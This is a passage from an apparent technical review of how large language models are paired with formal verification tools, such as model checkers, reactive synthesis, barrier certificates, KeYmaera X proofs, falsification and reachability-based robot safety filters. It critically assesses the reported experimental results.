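Twelve people tried four versions of the system. They rated the full version as performing better than GPT-4 without a model checker (p = 0.0013) and better than a version that didn't let them review the rules (p = 0.0011). Five participants gave up on the version without a review step after at most two attempts because it had mistranslated their rules. However, the study measured perceived performance, so it doesn't show that the full version's plans broke fewer rules.

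In *U-Define*, the same group (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sliders with labels that mark each rule as hard or soft. PRISM checks the hard rules, and a second language model rates how well the plan meets the soft ones, from one to five stars. Twelve everyday users made fewer corrections with this system than with a plain language model (p < 0.0001). Better plans may be only part of the reason, because each formal check took about three minutes in a 15-minute session, which left less time for corrections. Participants made even fewer corrections when they could use only hard rules, and the researchers attribute this partly to the delay.

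Half the participants were frustrated because the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation. As in the NuSMV study, language models wrote the model checker's input. The paper reports their "accuracy" as 83.12% for rules and 97.4% for plans, but these figures measure how closely the text matches a researcher's version, character by character. By this measure, "G(at_shelf)" is 92% similar to "G(!at_shelf)", although the first requires the robot always to be at the shelf and the second requires it never to be there. In an example from the study, a rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that the cook must get one at some point.

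Sometimes no revised plan can help because the user's request is impossible. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) check for this before planning starts. A language model translates the request into STL, and a program splits the formula into parts and computes the set of states from which the vehicle could satisfy each part. If the vehicle starts outside one of these sets, the language model explains the problem to the user and asks for a different request.

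In one test, a school bus had to reach three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but the only way to the third stop ran through a zone that was closed until 9:00. GPT-4o described the mission as feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 described it as possibly feasible. The program correctly rejected the mission. The test covered only one mission, with models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

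The program can accept an infeasible mission because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, each part may be feasible even if the whole isn't. For example, a robot may be able to reach either the dock or the charger within a minute, but not both. The program can also reject feasible missions, because some of the ways it splits a formula make the formula stricter. For example, "eventually be at the dock and on the left side" becomes "always be on the left side, and eventually be at the dock". A robot that starts on the right fails the first part immediately, although it could drive across.

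### Rule lists for new maps

Each of these systems repairs a plan for one situation. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one controller for many maps. In their main test, an agent on a square grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The agent must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and, on the way to each goal, avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

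The language model writes an ordered list of rules. One rule might allow any move that brings the agent closer to its next goal, doesn't hit a wall and isn't "risky", meaning that the agent can't slip into the obstacle's path or a later goal. In each state, the agent follows the first rule that allows at least one move. Rules may not contain any numbers except 0 and 1, which stops the model from writing a particular map's coordinates into them.

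PRISM then computes the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement on a few small training maps. In one example, the probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal was 0.187. The feedback identified a state in which 19.3% of runs failed, the rule that applied there, and the downward move that the rule allowed. That move had a 15% chance of slipping into the obstacle. The model added "not risky" to the rule, which removed such moves on every map. The feedback never includes the best move, so the model can't copy it.

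The guarantee applies to one rule list on one map, and passing the check on similar maps doesn't extend it to a new one. Before the agent starts on a new map, a program builds a model of that map, and PRISM computes a lower and an upper bound on each worst-case probability. The program deploys the rule list only if the less favourable bound meets the threshold for every requirement. Each requirement then holds with at least its stated probability, provided the model of the map is exact.

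Rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed this check on 91.3% of 42 unseen random grids and 89.4% of unseen grids with set layouts, some 20 cells wide. These figures measure how often the program can deploy a stored rule list, not how often the agent succeeds. No rule list passed on long games of Pac-Man. At the shorter of the two test lengths, the threshold was only 0.009 above the lowest achievable probability of being caught, so almost any imperfection made a rule list fail.

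The guarantee can also be weak, because its strength depends on the thresholds. A rule list can pass even if the agent hits the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on the way to each of the three goals. If those collisions happen in different runs, as few as 10% of runs avoid the obstacle on all three stages. The verified lists may do much better, but these requirements don't guarantee it.

The main advantage is speed. Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and synthesising a new controller for a grid took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. Writing a new rule list took about 13 minutes, so the method saves time only if the list works on several maps. For grids with set layouts, it had to work on about nine maps of 10 by 10 cells or three of 14 by 14.

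### Does the content of the feedback help?

A sound verifier is useful even if it never explains its decisions. A model that produces a correct plan one time in five will probably produce one within ten independent attempts, and the verifier can identify it. Explanations are worth adding only if they make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and block-stacking plans. The results generally got worse when GPT-4 criticised its own answers, and much better when a sound external verifier checked them. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to try again after each rejection. Arya and colleagues cite this study and one on code repair by Olausson and colleagues as evidence that, on deterministic tasks, fresh attempts work about as well as feedback.

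Newer experiments make a stronger case for feedback. Dai and colleagues ran 28 tasks five times with each of three language models, and varied what happened after the synthesis tool failed:

| After a synthesis failure | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 54.3% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Retry, told only that an error occurred | 63.6% | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| Retry with the full report | 87.9% | 81.4% | 76.4% |

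For GPT-5, the bare retries added 9 percentage points and the content of the reports another 24. For DeepSeek, the retries added more than the content. The benefit of full reports also depended heavily on the task. In the scene with the trucks and the arm, Qwen succeeded in 95% of runs with full reports and in none with bare retries. Without that scene, the benefit for Qwen falls from 23 points to 11. In the two household scenes, bare retries did about as well as full reports for all three models.

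However, a bare retry continues a conversation that contains the failed plan, so the model may stay too close to it. Arya and colleagues made the fairer comparison by replacing the feedback with new attempts from the original prompt. On random grids, feedback led to verified rule lists on 91.3% of unseen maps and fresh attempts on 77.0%, with about 56 calls to the language model in each case. The model's first answer scored 76.2%, so dozens of fresh attempts added less than one percentage point. The calls with feedback had longer prompts, so the amounts of computation weren't quite equal.

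On grids with set layouts, most of the improvement came from fresh attempts, which raised the score from 43.1% to 75.0%. Feedback raised it to 89.4%. Both methods also included an automatic search that improved the rule lists through small edits. Without that search, feedback scored 71.8%, below the 75.0% that fresh attempts scored with it.

*Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) used language models to design numerical operators. Its verifier accepted revised proposals about as often as fresh ones, 20 of 42 (48%) compared with 25 of 55 (45%).

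The most likely explanation is that feedback helps when it points to a fault that the model can fix locally, such as a risky move or two trucks at the same crossing. If the plan's whole approach is wrong, a fresh start may work just as well. The model must also be able to use the feedback. Ye and Yin's smallest model barely improved even when users explained its mistakes. Stechly and colleagues used GPT-4, so the newer results may differ partly because the models are better. Engineers can also combine feedback with fresh starts, as in Arya and colleagues' full method, which starts six or eight separate attempts and gives each up to seven rounds of feedback.

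### Training on the verifier's results

The corrections described so far last for only one task, but researchers can also use a verifier's results to train the language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2024), Yang and colleagues had a model write several controllers for the same driving task. They used a model checker to test each controller against a list of specifications, ranked the controllers by how many specifications each one satisfied, and fine-tuned the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The share of specifications satisfied rose from 60% to 90%.

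This method needs no human ratings, but counting specifications treats them all as equally important. A controller that breaks only the rule about yielding to pedestrians would rank above one that breaks two minor rules. The specifications must include goals as well as prohibitions, because a car that never moves breaks few safety rules.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses a verifier's results as training rewards, so that the model learns to write plans that satisfy safety constraints. Nukapotula and colleagues point out that these constraints cover only the discrete states a plan visits, whereas EvoPlan also checks the robot's path between them. In either case, training can make good plans more common but can't guarantee that any particular plan is good, so the verifier still has to check every plan before the robot carries it out.

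## Benchmark comparisons with specialised synthesis and proof tools

Most of the experiments so far compared language models with and without a formal tool. An engineer who already has a good synthesis tool will want to know whether adding a language model solves problems that the tool can't solve alone. Researchers have tested this on circuits, on certificates for continuous systems, and on proofs about systems that mix software with physical motion. In each test, a formal checker verifies the answers, so convincing but wrong ones don't count as solutions.

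### Writing circuits from temporal logic

Reactive synthesis constructs a controller that reads inputs and produces outputs at every step, and satisfies its specification whatever inputs arrive. Synthesis tools compete on such tasks every year at SYNTCOMP. The 2025 edition had 1,586 problems, each an LTL specification in a compact notation.

One problem is to build a completion detector for 27 clients. Each client sends a signal when it finishes a job, and the detector must raise its output only when every client has signalled since the output was last raised. A tool that translates the formula into an automaton may have to distinguish all 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible sets of finished clients. The circuit in *Natural Synthesis* needs only a 27-bit register, with one bit per client. At each step it sets the bits of the clients that signal. When all 27 are set, it raises the output and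 clears the register.

The language model writes its circuits in Verilog, a standard hardware language, and gets up to two chances to repair each one if the model checker nuXmv finds a counterexample. For problems that have no solution, the model must instead write a circuit for an environment that defeats every possible controller. For a robot on its way to a dock, such an environment might be a person who blocks the only aisle forever. Because nuXmv checks the environment circuit too, the model can't score by just declaring hard problems impossible.

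| Problems solved, out of 1,586 | First attempt | After one counterexample | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| ltlsynt (competition winner) | 1,297 | – | – |
| SemML (runner-up) | 1,295 | – | – |

GPT-5.5 solved more problems on its first attempt than ltlsynt, the best dedicated tool. After two rounds of feedback, it had solved 92%, compared with ltlsynt's 82%. Gemini outperformed ltlsynt only after feedback. GPT-5.5 solved 75 of the 194 problems it had initially failed after receiving counterexamples, but the study had no comparison with two fresh attempts without feedback, so some of those 75 may be due to the extra tries alone.

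Many of the 1,586 problems are the same specification at different sizes. The detector, for example, appears ten times. Language models seem to have the greatest advantage at large sizes. On 57 specifications, each at the largest size in the competition, ltlsynt and SemML both solved 19, while GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41 and Gemini 38.

### The effect of reasoning tokens

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which are measured in reasoning tokens. The researchers varied how many GPT-5.5 could use, without any counterexamples:

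| Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 123 |
| Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

With no reasoning, the model has to write the circuit without first working out what information the circuit must store, and it solves only 8% of the problems. The first thousand tokens of reasoning add 788 solved problems, and the last 1,500 or so add only 14.

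The fall to 123 is also some evidence against memorisation, because a model reproducing stored solutions shouldn't need thousands of tokens to do it. SYNTCOMP's problems are public, so GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training, although the researchers removed all names and comments. A memorised circuit that passed nuXmv's check would still be correct, but it would be little evidence that the model can solve new problems.

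### An earlier study with the opposite result

Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) had found in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* that ltlsynt was far ahead of GPT-5. They gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of the 433 SYNTCOMP problems marked as solvable, with medium reasoning, a limit of 16,384 output tokens and no feedback. GPT-5 solved 229 (53%), while ltlsynt produced circuits for 396 (91%). *Natural Synthesis* lists the GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, which greatly understates its success rate.

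Only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures were circuits that nuXmv proved wrong. In 72 cases the model ran out of tokens before it answered, in 51 it made a syntax error, and in 41 nuXmv timed out. GPT-5 solved 229 problems when it wrote in SMV, nuXmv's own input language, but only 150 when it wrote in AIGER, a low-level format that lists individual logic gates.

*Natural Synthesis* attributes the different conclusions to its counterexamples, larger reasoning budgets, use of Verilog and inclusion of unsolvable problems. Its results suggest that some of these matter little. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems before it saw any counterexample. With medium reasoning, the setting that Egolf and colleagues used, it still solved 81%. It also did about equally well on solvable and unsolvable problems. The remaining possible explanations are Verilog, the token limit and the use of a newer model than GPT-5, which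 the paper doesn't list. The newer model and the more convenient language probably account for most of the gap, but nobody has tested them separately.

### Time, money and checking

The competition gave each dedicated tool 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory per problem. GPT-5.5 takes about four minutes to answer a hard problem, and each nuXmv check may use another ten minutes and 32 gigabytes. The dedicated tools had more time, but they ran on ordinary processors. GPT-5.5 ran on data-centre hardware that does far more computation per minute, so the two budgets cannot be compared directly.

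Egolf and colleagues gave both ltlsynt and GPT-5 ten minutes. On the problems that each solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average and GPT-5 took 107 seconds. GPT-5's answers cost about nine cents each.

Verification also limits the language models' scores. Circuits from ltlsynt are correct by construction, but a language model's circuit counts only if nuXmv finishes proving it correct. nuXmv can run out of time on large circuits whatever produced them, as it did on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 circuits. GPT-5.5's count of 1,467 is therefore a lower limit on the number of correct circuits it wrote.

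It makes sense to run ltlsynt first, since it usually succeeds within seconds, and then give the remaining problems to the language model. GPT-5.5 must have solved at least 170 problems that ltlsynt missed, while the older GPT-5 solved only five.

This success doesn't carry over directly to warehouse robots. The competition's specifications fit in a prompt, but the grid for Reissig and colleagues' maze has 37 million transitions.

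### Circuits from English descriptions

The researchers also wrote English descriptions of the 57 large specifications and gave them to Gemini. In one version of the test, Gemini first translated each description into a formula and then wrote a circuit to satisfy that formula. On average over three runs, 33.7 of the 57 circuits satisfied Gemini's own formula, but only 25.7 satisfied both that formula and the reference. For about eight circuits per run, a user would have had a valid proof that the circuit satisfied Gemini's formula, but no proof that it did what the description asked.

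The quality of the translations is hard to measure. In an average run, 12.7 formulas still had syntax errors after three attempts, 9.3 were equivalent to the reference, 8.7 were not, and the equivalence check timed out on the other 26.3. A formula that doesn't match the reference isn't always wrong, since the English may allow more than one reading.

Gemini did slightly better when it wrote circuits directly from the description (31.7 satisfied the reference) than when it went through a formula (30.0). However, a user without a reference needs a formula to check the circuit against, so the description still has to be translated.

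### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Unlike circuits, vehicles have infinitely many states, so researchers can use certificates to verify their continuous motion. A barrier certificate B is non-negative on every starting state, negative on every unsafe state, and increasing wherever it equals zero. These conditions guarantee that no trajectory leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, because B would have to pass through zero and turn negative along the way, and it is increasing whenever it equals zero. For systems that move in discrete steps, the last condition is replaced by the requirement that B stays non-negative after any step from a state where it is non-negative.

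A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target point. It is zero at that point, positive everywhere else in some region, and decreasing along every motion in that region. If the set of states where V is at most some number c is bounded and lies inside the region, a trajectory that starts in the set can't leave it, because V would have to rise. Cao and colleagues use a standard theorem that every such trajectory converges to the target point. If the set also contains every starting state and no obstacle, V certifies both parts of a reach-avoid task, since the robot never leaves the set and gets as close to the target as the user wants in finite time.

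### Four proof obligations for one barrier

The earlier example from Cao and colleagues, in which the barrier is the unit circle, has four proof obligations. The system moves according to

x₁′ = x₂ + u₁,

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

where both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. Along with the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the language model proposed the control rule

u₁ = −x₁ / (1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂ / (1 + x₂²).

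The first obligation is that the inputs stay within their limits, which they do because |x / (1 + x²)| never exceeds ½. The second is that B is non-negative on the starting disc, which has radius 0.6 around the origin. B is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 there. The third is that B is negative on the unsafe disc, which has radius 1 around (2, 2). The disc's nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin, so B is at most about −2.3 on the disc.

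The remaining obligation is that B′, the rate at which B changes as the system moves, is positive on the unit circle, where B = 0. Substituting the equations of motion gives

B′ = 2x₁² / (1 + x₁²) + 2x₂² / (1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are then at least x₁² and x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ has absolute value at most ½, and the bracket in front of it lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term can't be negative, because a cosine is never below −1. So B′ is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

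This argument takes only a few lines by hand, and the Lean proof follows essentially the same steps, but it is the only obligation the SMT solvers couldn't settle. Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, dReal requires bounded variables, which this system doesn't have, and cvc5 ran out of time.

### BarrierBench: one attempt against twenty-five

*BarrierBench* tests certificate-finding on 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the language model must design the controller as well. The study compared a single prompt with a full system that can make many attempts:

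| Systems solved, out of 100 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 41 | 17 |
| Full system | 90 | 46 |

The full system first searches a store of solved problems for a similar one and adds it to the prompt. It tests each proposed certificate on 5,000 sample states and sends those that pass to an SMT solver. When a certificate fails, the model can refine it up to four times, and the process can be repeated for up to five forms of certificate, which allows 25 candidates per system, compared with one for the baseline.

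Of the 90 systems that Claude solved, it solved 49 with its first candidate, 14 by refining that candidate, and 27 in later rounds. The first-candidate count is the fairest comparison with the single prompt, and it rose from 41 to 49 with the store of solved problems. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for this gain runs from −6 to 22 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

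We can't tell how much of the gain comes from the feedback, because the study had no baseline with 25 fresh attempts and the same solver. As with plans, extra attempts and a sound check may explain much of it. The paper concludes that language models "cannot independently design valid barrier certificates". That is too strong for an experiment that gave them one try, especially since Claude succeeded in 41 of 100 cases. Both models are also old now.

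Some of the proofs may be weaker than they look, because the system could replace a sine or cosine with a polynomial when a solver couldn't handle it. If it used x − x³/6 for sin x, for example, the two would agree closely near zero, but at x = 2.5 the sine is about 0.60 and the polynomial about −0.10. Unless the proof allows for that error, it applies only to the approximated dynamics.

### From 233 problems to 80

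Cao and colleagues built a new benchmark, DynaCertBench, partly because the existing ones repeat themselves. They collected 133 entries from 15 papers and all 100 from *BarrierBench*, then removed about two thirds of them:

| | From papers | From BarrierBench |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 24 | 0 |
| Same equations with other settings | 22 | 1 |
| Close variants of another system | 31 | 13 |
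| Simpler than they appear | 0 | 54 |
| Outside the benchmark's scope | 8 | 0 |
| Kept | 48 | 32 |

A system is "simpler than it appears" if, for example, the controller can cancel all the difficult terms, or if the extra variables have no effect on the rest. One of the examples printed in *BarrierBench* has the rule

next x₁ = x₁ + 0.01(−100x₁ − x₂), next x₂ = x₂ + 0.01(x₁ − 100x₂).

This simplifies to −0.01x₂ and 0.01x₁, so every step brings the state a hundred times closer to the origin. Any circle that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones is therefore a valid certificate.

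The 90% figure is harder to interpret because the hundred problems cover only 32 distinct systems, which provides less evidence than a hundred different systems would. The repetition also favours a method that looks up similar problems it has already solved. An engineer with an unusual machine would have fewer such problems to draw on.

The pruning disproportionately removed systems with many variables. Only seven of the 29 entries with five or more variables remained, and none of those came from *BarrierBench*. The researchers therefore added 11 extended versions of existing systems and 14 new ones with five to ten variables, bringing the total to 105.

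### LLM2Cert on the new benchmark

LLM2Cert, the system that produced the barrier in the worked example, found and verified certificates for 81 of the 105 systems (77.1%) using GPT-5.6 Sol. Cao and colleagues compared it with reduced versions:

| Systems verified | Literature (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
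| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The headline gain of 17.1 percentage points is the difference between 63 systems solved with one proposal and 81 solved by the full version. The researchers never ran the one-proposal version. They counted the systems that the full version had solved without feedback, so the one-proposal total could not have exceeded the full version's. The other 18 successes depended on feedback.

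The row for SMT solvers alone is more informative, because Cao and colleagues describe it as the same set-up as in *BarrierBench*. Adding Lean to that set-up raised the total from 57 to 81, and the count on the new systems from one to eight out of 14. Published certificates for the new systems are also the least likely to have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data, so this result may be the best guide to performance on new problems, although its 95% interval is wide, from about 33% to 79%.

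LLM2Cert verified 45 of 54 safety problems and 21 of 26 stability problems. It did less well at proving that a given set of starting states converges to a target point, succeeding on 8 of 12 problems. This task is the most like the "reach" half of reach-avoid. Most of the 24 failures overall happened because time ran out or the model never produced a usable proposal.

### LLM2Cert against conventional tools

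The study also ran five tools that don't use language models. Each can handle only some of the 105 systems, so the comparison covers a different subset for each tool:

| Tool | Systems it can handle | Verified under its own rules | Still verified under exact conditions | LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| FOSSIL 2.0 (neural networks and SMT) | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
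| Neural barriers with bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning and SMT | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF (polynomial neural networks) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

LLM2Cert verified 23 systems that none of the five tools could, and the tools verified two that LLM2Cert couldn't. This gap probably overstates LLM2Cert's advantage over a conventional tool used by an expert. The benchmark took 17 of its literature systems from the two FOSSIL papers, which report verifying them, so FOSSIL's score of 8 out of 49 suggests that it needs settings chosen for each problem.

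The exact conditions are also stricter than some users need. Several tools leave out a small region around the target point, where the quantities they compare are close to zero. They therefore prove that the system gets near the point, but not that it settles there. That may be enough for a robot that only has to come within half a metre of a dock. Accepting a numerical tolerance is a more serious weakness, because a real violation smaller than the tolerance could go undetected.

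A further experiment tested Lean and the solvers on the same 81 certificates. SMT solvers alone proved 59, including all 41 that involve only polynomials, and took under four seconds on average. They proved 58 within 30 seconds per obligation, and raising the limit to 15 minutes added only one. Lean alone proved 64, including 34 of the 40 that involve functions such as cosines, but took almost ten minutes for each. The full system tries the fast solvers where they are likely to work and uses Lean for the rest.

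The content of the feedback mattered far more for repairing Lean proofs than it often did for repairing plans. The researchers tested a language model on 26 obligations whose first proof had failed. The model repaired one when told only that its proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when given a version that sorted the errors and suggested the names of existing lemmas. The difference between 17 and 21 could be chance, and the sample slightly favours the sorted version because it came from systems where that version had already worked at least once. The difference between 1 and 17 is too large for chance or this bias to explain. Error messages identify the exact line to fix, and feedback helps most with such local faults.

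### Proofs about games against the environment

A barrier certificate describes a fixed rule of motion. Many real controllers also switch between modes while other people or machines act unpredictably. Engineers can model these systems as hybrid games, in which a controller plays against an adversary that represents everything uncertain. Both players make discrete choices while the physical state changes continuously. Proofs about such games in the proof assistant KeYmaera X can cover unlimited running time and unspecified constants, such as the weight of a train, but experts usually have to write the proofs by hand.

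Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write the proofs instead. In one of their five cases, a forest department must keep prey x and predators y above minimum numbers. The populations change according to

x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy.

The department can release more animals, but the adversary decides how long it must wait between releases. The solution is to bring the populations to their balance points, x = g/d and y = a/b, where both rates of change are zero and the populations stay constant however long the wait lasts. This works if neither population starts above its balance point and both balance points are above the minimum. GPT-5 found this strategy and turned it into a 49-line proof that KeYmaera X accepted.

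GPT-5 proved all five cases, while KeYmaera X's built-in automation proved none. The cases were chosen to be hard for existing tools, so the automation's score of zero doesn't measure how often it fails in general. The result does show that GPT-5 can prove some theorems that previously needed an expert.

Each case had a budget of $24 for calls to GPT-5, split between two batches of four runs, and each batch stopped at its first proof. Nine of the ten batches produced a proof, but the first batch for the forest used up its $12 without finding one.

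After every failed attempt, GPT-5 wrote a summary of what it had learned, and it was given only that summary for the next attempt. When the researchers gave it the full list of past attempts and error messages instead, it proved two cases out of five, three fewer than with summaries. This is weak evidence that summaries help, because if both versions were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same version one time in four. The result fits the Lean experiment, where sorted errors worked at least as well as raw ones.

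The case closest to a reach-avoid task is a coolant system for a nuclear power plant. The system must absorb a required amount of heat before a deadline without discharging more coolant than permitted, and its controller can change the flow only at intervals. Kabra and colleagues say that a human expert took three days to prove this case. GPT-5's first batch took 47 minutes and cost $6.90.

The theorem included a long formula for the conditions under which the coolant system can succeed, such as having enough time and discharge capacity left. In a harder test, GPT-5 had to find the starting conditions as well as the control strategy. It worked backwards from the end of the game and guessed a formula wherever direct calculation was impractical, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checked each guess. With four runs and $10 per case, it succeeded in four cases out of five, compared with none for the previous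 tool. The coolant system was evidently the case that failed, since no other case used up its budget. GPT-5 could therefore prove this reach-avoid case when given the right conditions, but it couldn't find them itself.

One reduced version of this system, which skipped the initial step where GPT-5 planned its strategy, produced three verified solutions, but one of them wasn't the solution the user had described. KeYmaera X can confirm that a strategy wins the game, but not that it is the strategy the user asked for.

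### Searching for violations

When engineers cannot prove that a system meets its specification, they can still use falsification, which searches for inputs that make a simulation of the system violate the specification. Most tools treat this as a numerical problem and adjust the inputs to reduce the STL robustness until it falls below zero.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives this search to a language model. In one test, a car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three over a 50-second run. With full throttle at only the first three moments, the throttle starts to fall after about 17 seconds, and the car reaches a top speed of 119.6 within the time limit. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2,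 which violates the requirement.

A language model can infer from the word "throttle" that the throttle makes the car faster, whereas a numerical optimiser has to discover this through trial and error. The prompt also includes earlier results and the moment at which the system came closest to a violation. On 14 of 21 specifications from a standard competition, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than the established falsification tools. On six, it typically found a violation with its first simulation.

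The comparison counts simulations rather than time or money, which suits engineers whose simulations take hours. If a simulation takes a fraction of a second, a conventional tool could run hundreds before the language model produces its first suggestion. The advantage may also shrink for a system whose signals have uninformative names. Even with good suggestions, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe.

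## Robot trials with a safety filter at run time

A safety filter can check each action that the language model chooses, even if nobody has verified the robot's plan in advance. Trials of such filters need to measure both how often the robot does something unsafe and how often it finishes its task, because a robot could avoid unsafe actions by never moving.

### Predicting where the robot could end up

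The filter that Hafez and colleagues built has no equations for the robot's motion. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, showed how to predict the motion from recordings instead. Engineers drive the robot around and record its state before each step, the command it received, and its state afterwards. Hafez and colleagues recorded 600 steps in an empty environment. A program fits a linear model M to the recordings and computes a set that should contain every state the robot could be in after its next step:

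next set = M(current set, command) + W + Z_L + Z_ε.

Adding two sets means adding every point in one to every point in the other. W contains all the noise that can disturb a single step. Z_L covers the model's errors on the recorded steps, and Z_ε covers errors that might occur between them. Each set is a zonotope, which contains every point you can reach by starting at a centre and adding a fixed list of vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. Computers can add zonotopes quickly, so the filter can run while the robot drives.

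Suppose a warehouse robot is at (2.00, 1.00), in metres, and the language model proposes driving east at 0.4 metres per second for half a second. The fitted model predicts that the robot will end up at (2.20, 1.00). Four uncertainties surround this point, each the same size along both axes:

| Source of uncertainty | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Error in the starting position | ±0.02 m |
| Errors of the model on recorded steps | ±0.03 m |
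| Noise during the new step | ±0.01 m |
| Gaps between the recorded steps | ±0.03 m |

The model was wrong by at most 0.02 metres on the recorded steps, but noise of 0.01 metres may have hidden a larger error, so the second allowance is 0.03 metres. The last allowance is for behaviour between the recordings. If every possible speed is within 0.05 metres per second of a recorded speed, and the distance travelled changes by at most 0.6 metres for each change of 1 metre per second, that behaviour could differ by up to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 metres.

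The allowances add up to 0.09 metres, so the robot could end up anywhere from 2.11 to 2.29 along the first axis and from 0.91 to 1.09 along the second. A shelf, enlarged by the robot's radius, occupies 2.25 to 2.60 along the first axis and 0.60 to 1.40 along the second. The predicted end point is 0.05 metres short of the enlarged shelf, but the range of possible end points extends 0.04 metres into it.

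The filter checks whether the two shapes overlap by computing v, the factor by which both would have to grow or shrink around their centres to just touch. They overlap if v is at most 1. Here the centres are 0.225 metres apart and the half-widths add up to 0.09 + 0.175 = 0.265 metres, so v is about 0.85 and the filter rejects the move.

It then tries to repair the move by computing how v changes with the command, adjusting the command to increase v, and repeating the test. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second raises v to about 1.04, enough to clear the shelf by one centimetre. The later steps of the plan must also pass, and each adds another 0.07 metres of uncertainty, so the robot would probably have to turn as well.

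If the filter can't find a repair in time, the robot keeps following the last plan that passed. Every plan the filter accepts ends in a stop, so the robot always has a safe way to brake. Hafez and colleagues' safety theorem follows by induction, because the robot starts with a safe stop available and every accepted plan includes one.

### Assumptions and results

The theorem needs a correct bound on the noise and enough data to cover the robot's behaviour. Alanwar and colleagues acknowledge that the two numbers behind the last allowance are hard to determine in practice. They suggest using the steepest change in the recordings to estimate how sharply the robot's response can change. This estimate can be too low, because the true maximum may lie between two recordings.

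The 600 steps are probably also too few. If the response depends on heading, speed and turning rate, 600 evenly spread points give only about eight values of each, with neighbouring headings some 45 degrees apart. Hafez and colleagues' algorithm also adds only half the allowance in Alanwar and colleagues' formula, and the paper doesn't explain why.

In simulation, GPT-4o drove a small two-wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, among cube-shaped obstacles and through a furnished house. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions. They also tested a filter that checks only one step ahead, and some collisions still happened even though it had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles instead of 0.1. The reachability check took 0.04 seconds for a three-step plan with three obstacles and 0.22 seconds for a ten-step plan with five. GPT-4o could update its plan at most 1.5 times a second, so it was slower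 than the check.

The physical trial used a JetRacer, a small model car, which drove around several boxes to its goal. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either robot or any results for GPT-4o without a filter, so we can't calculate a failure rate or tell how many collisions the filter prevented. The trial does show that the system can run on real hardware.

### Filters that enforce temporal logic

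Reachability analysis can keep a robot away from shelves, but some rules concern the order of events, such as "turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman et al., 2023) presents a "safety chip" that enforces such rules. GPT-4 writes the rules as LTL formulas, an expert checks them, and a program combines them into one automaton. Before each action, a monitor works out which state the automaton would move to. If the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state from there, the monitor blocks the action and GPT-4 receives an explanation of which rule the action would break.

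The safety chip can require actions as well as forbid them. In one run, the robot put a book on a shelf and tried to stop, but a rule required it to deliver some mail afterwards. The monitor rejected "stop" until the robot had delivered the mail.

Yang and colleagues tested the chip on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of tests used only rules about the order in which the robot could enter rooms, and the other used more varied rules about objects.

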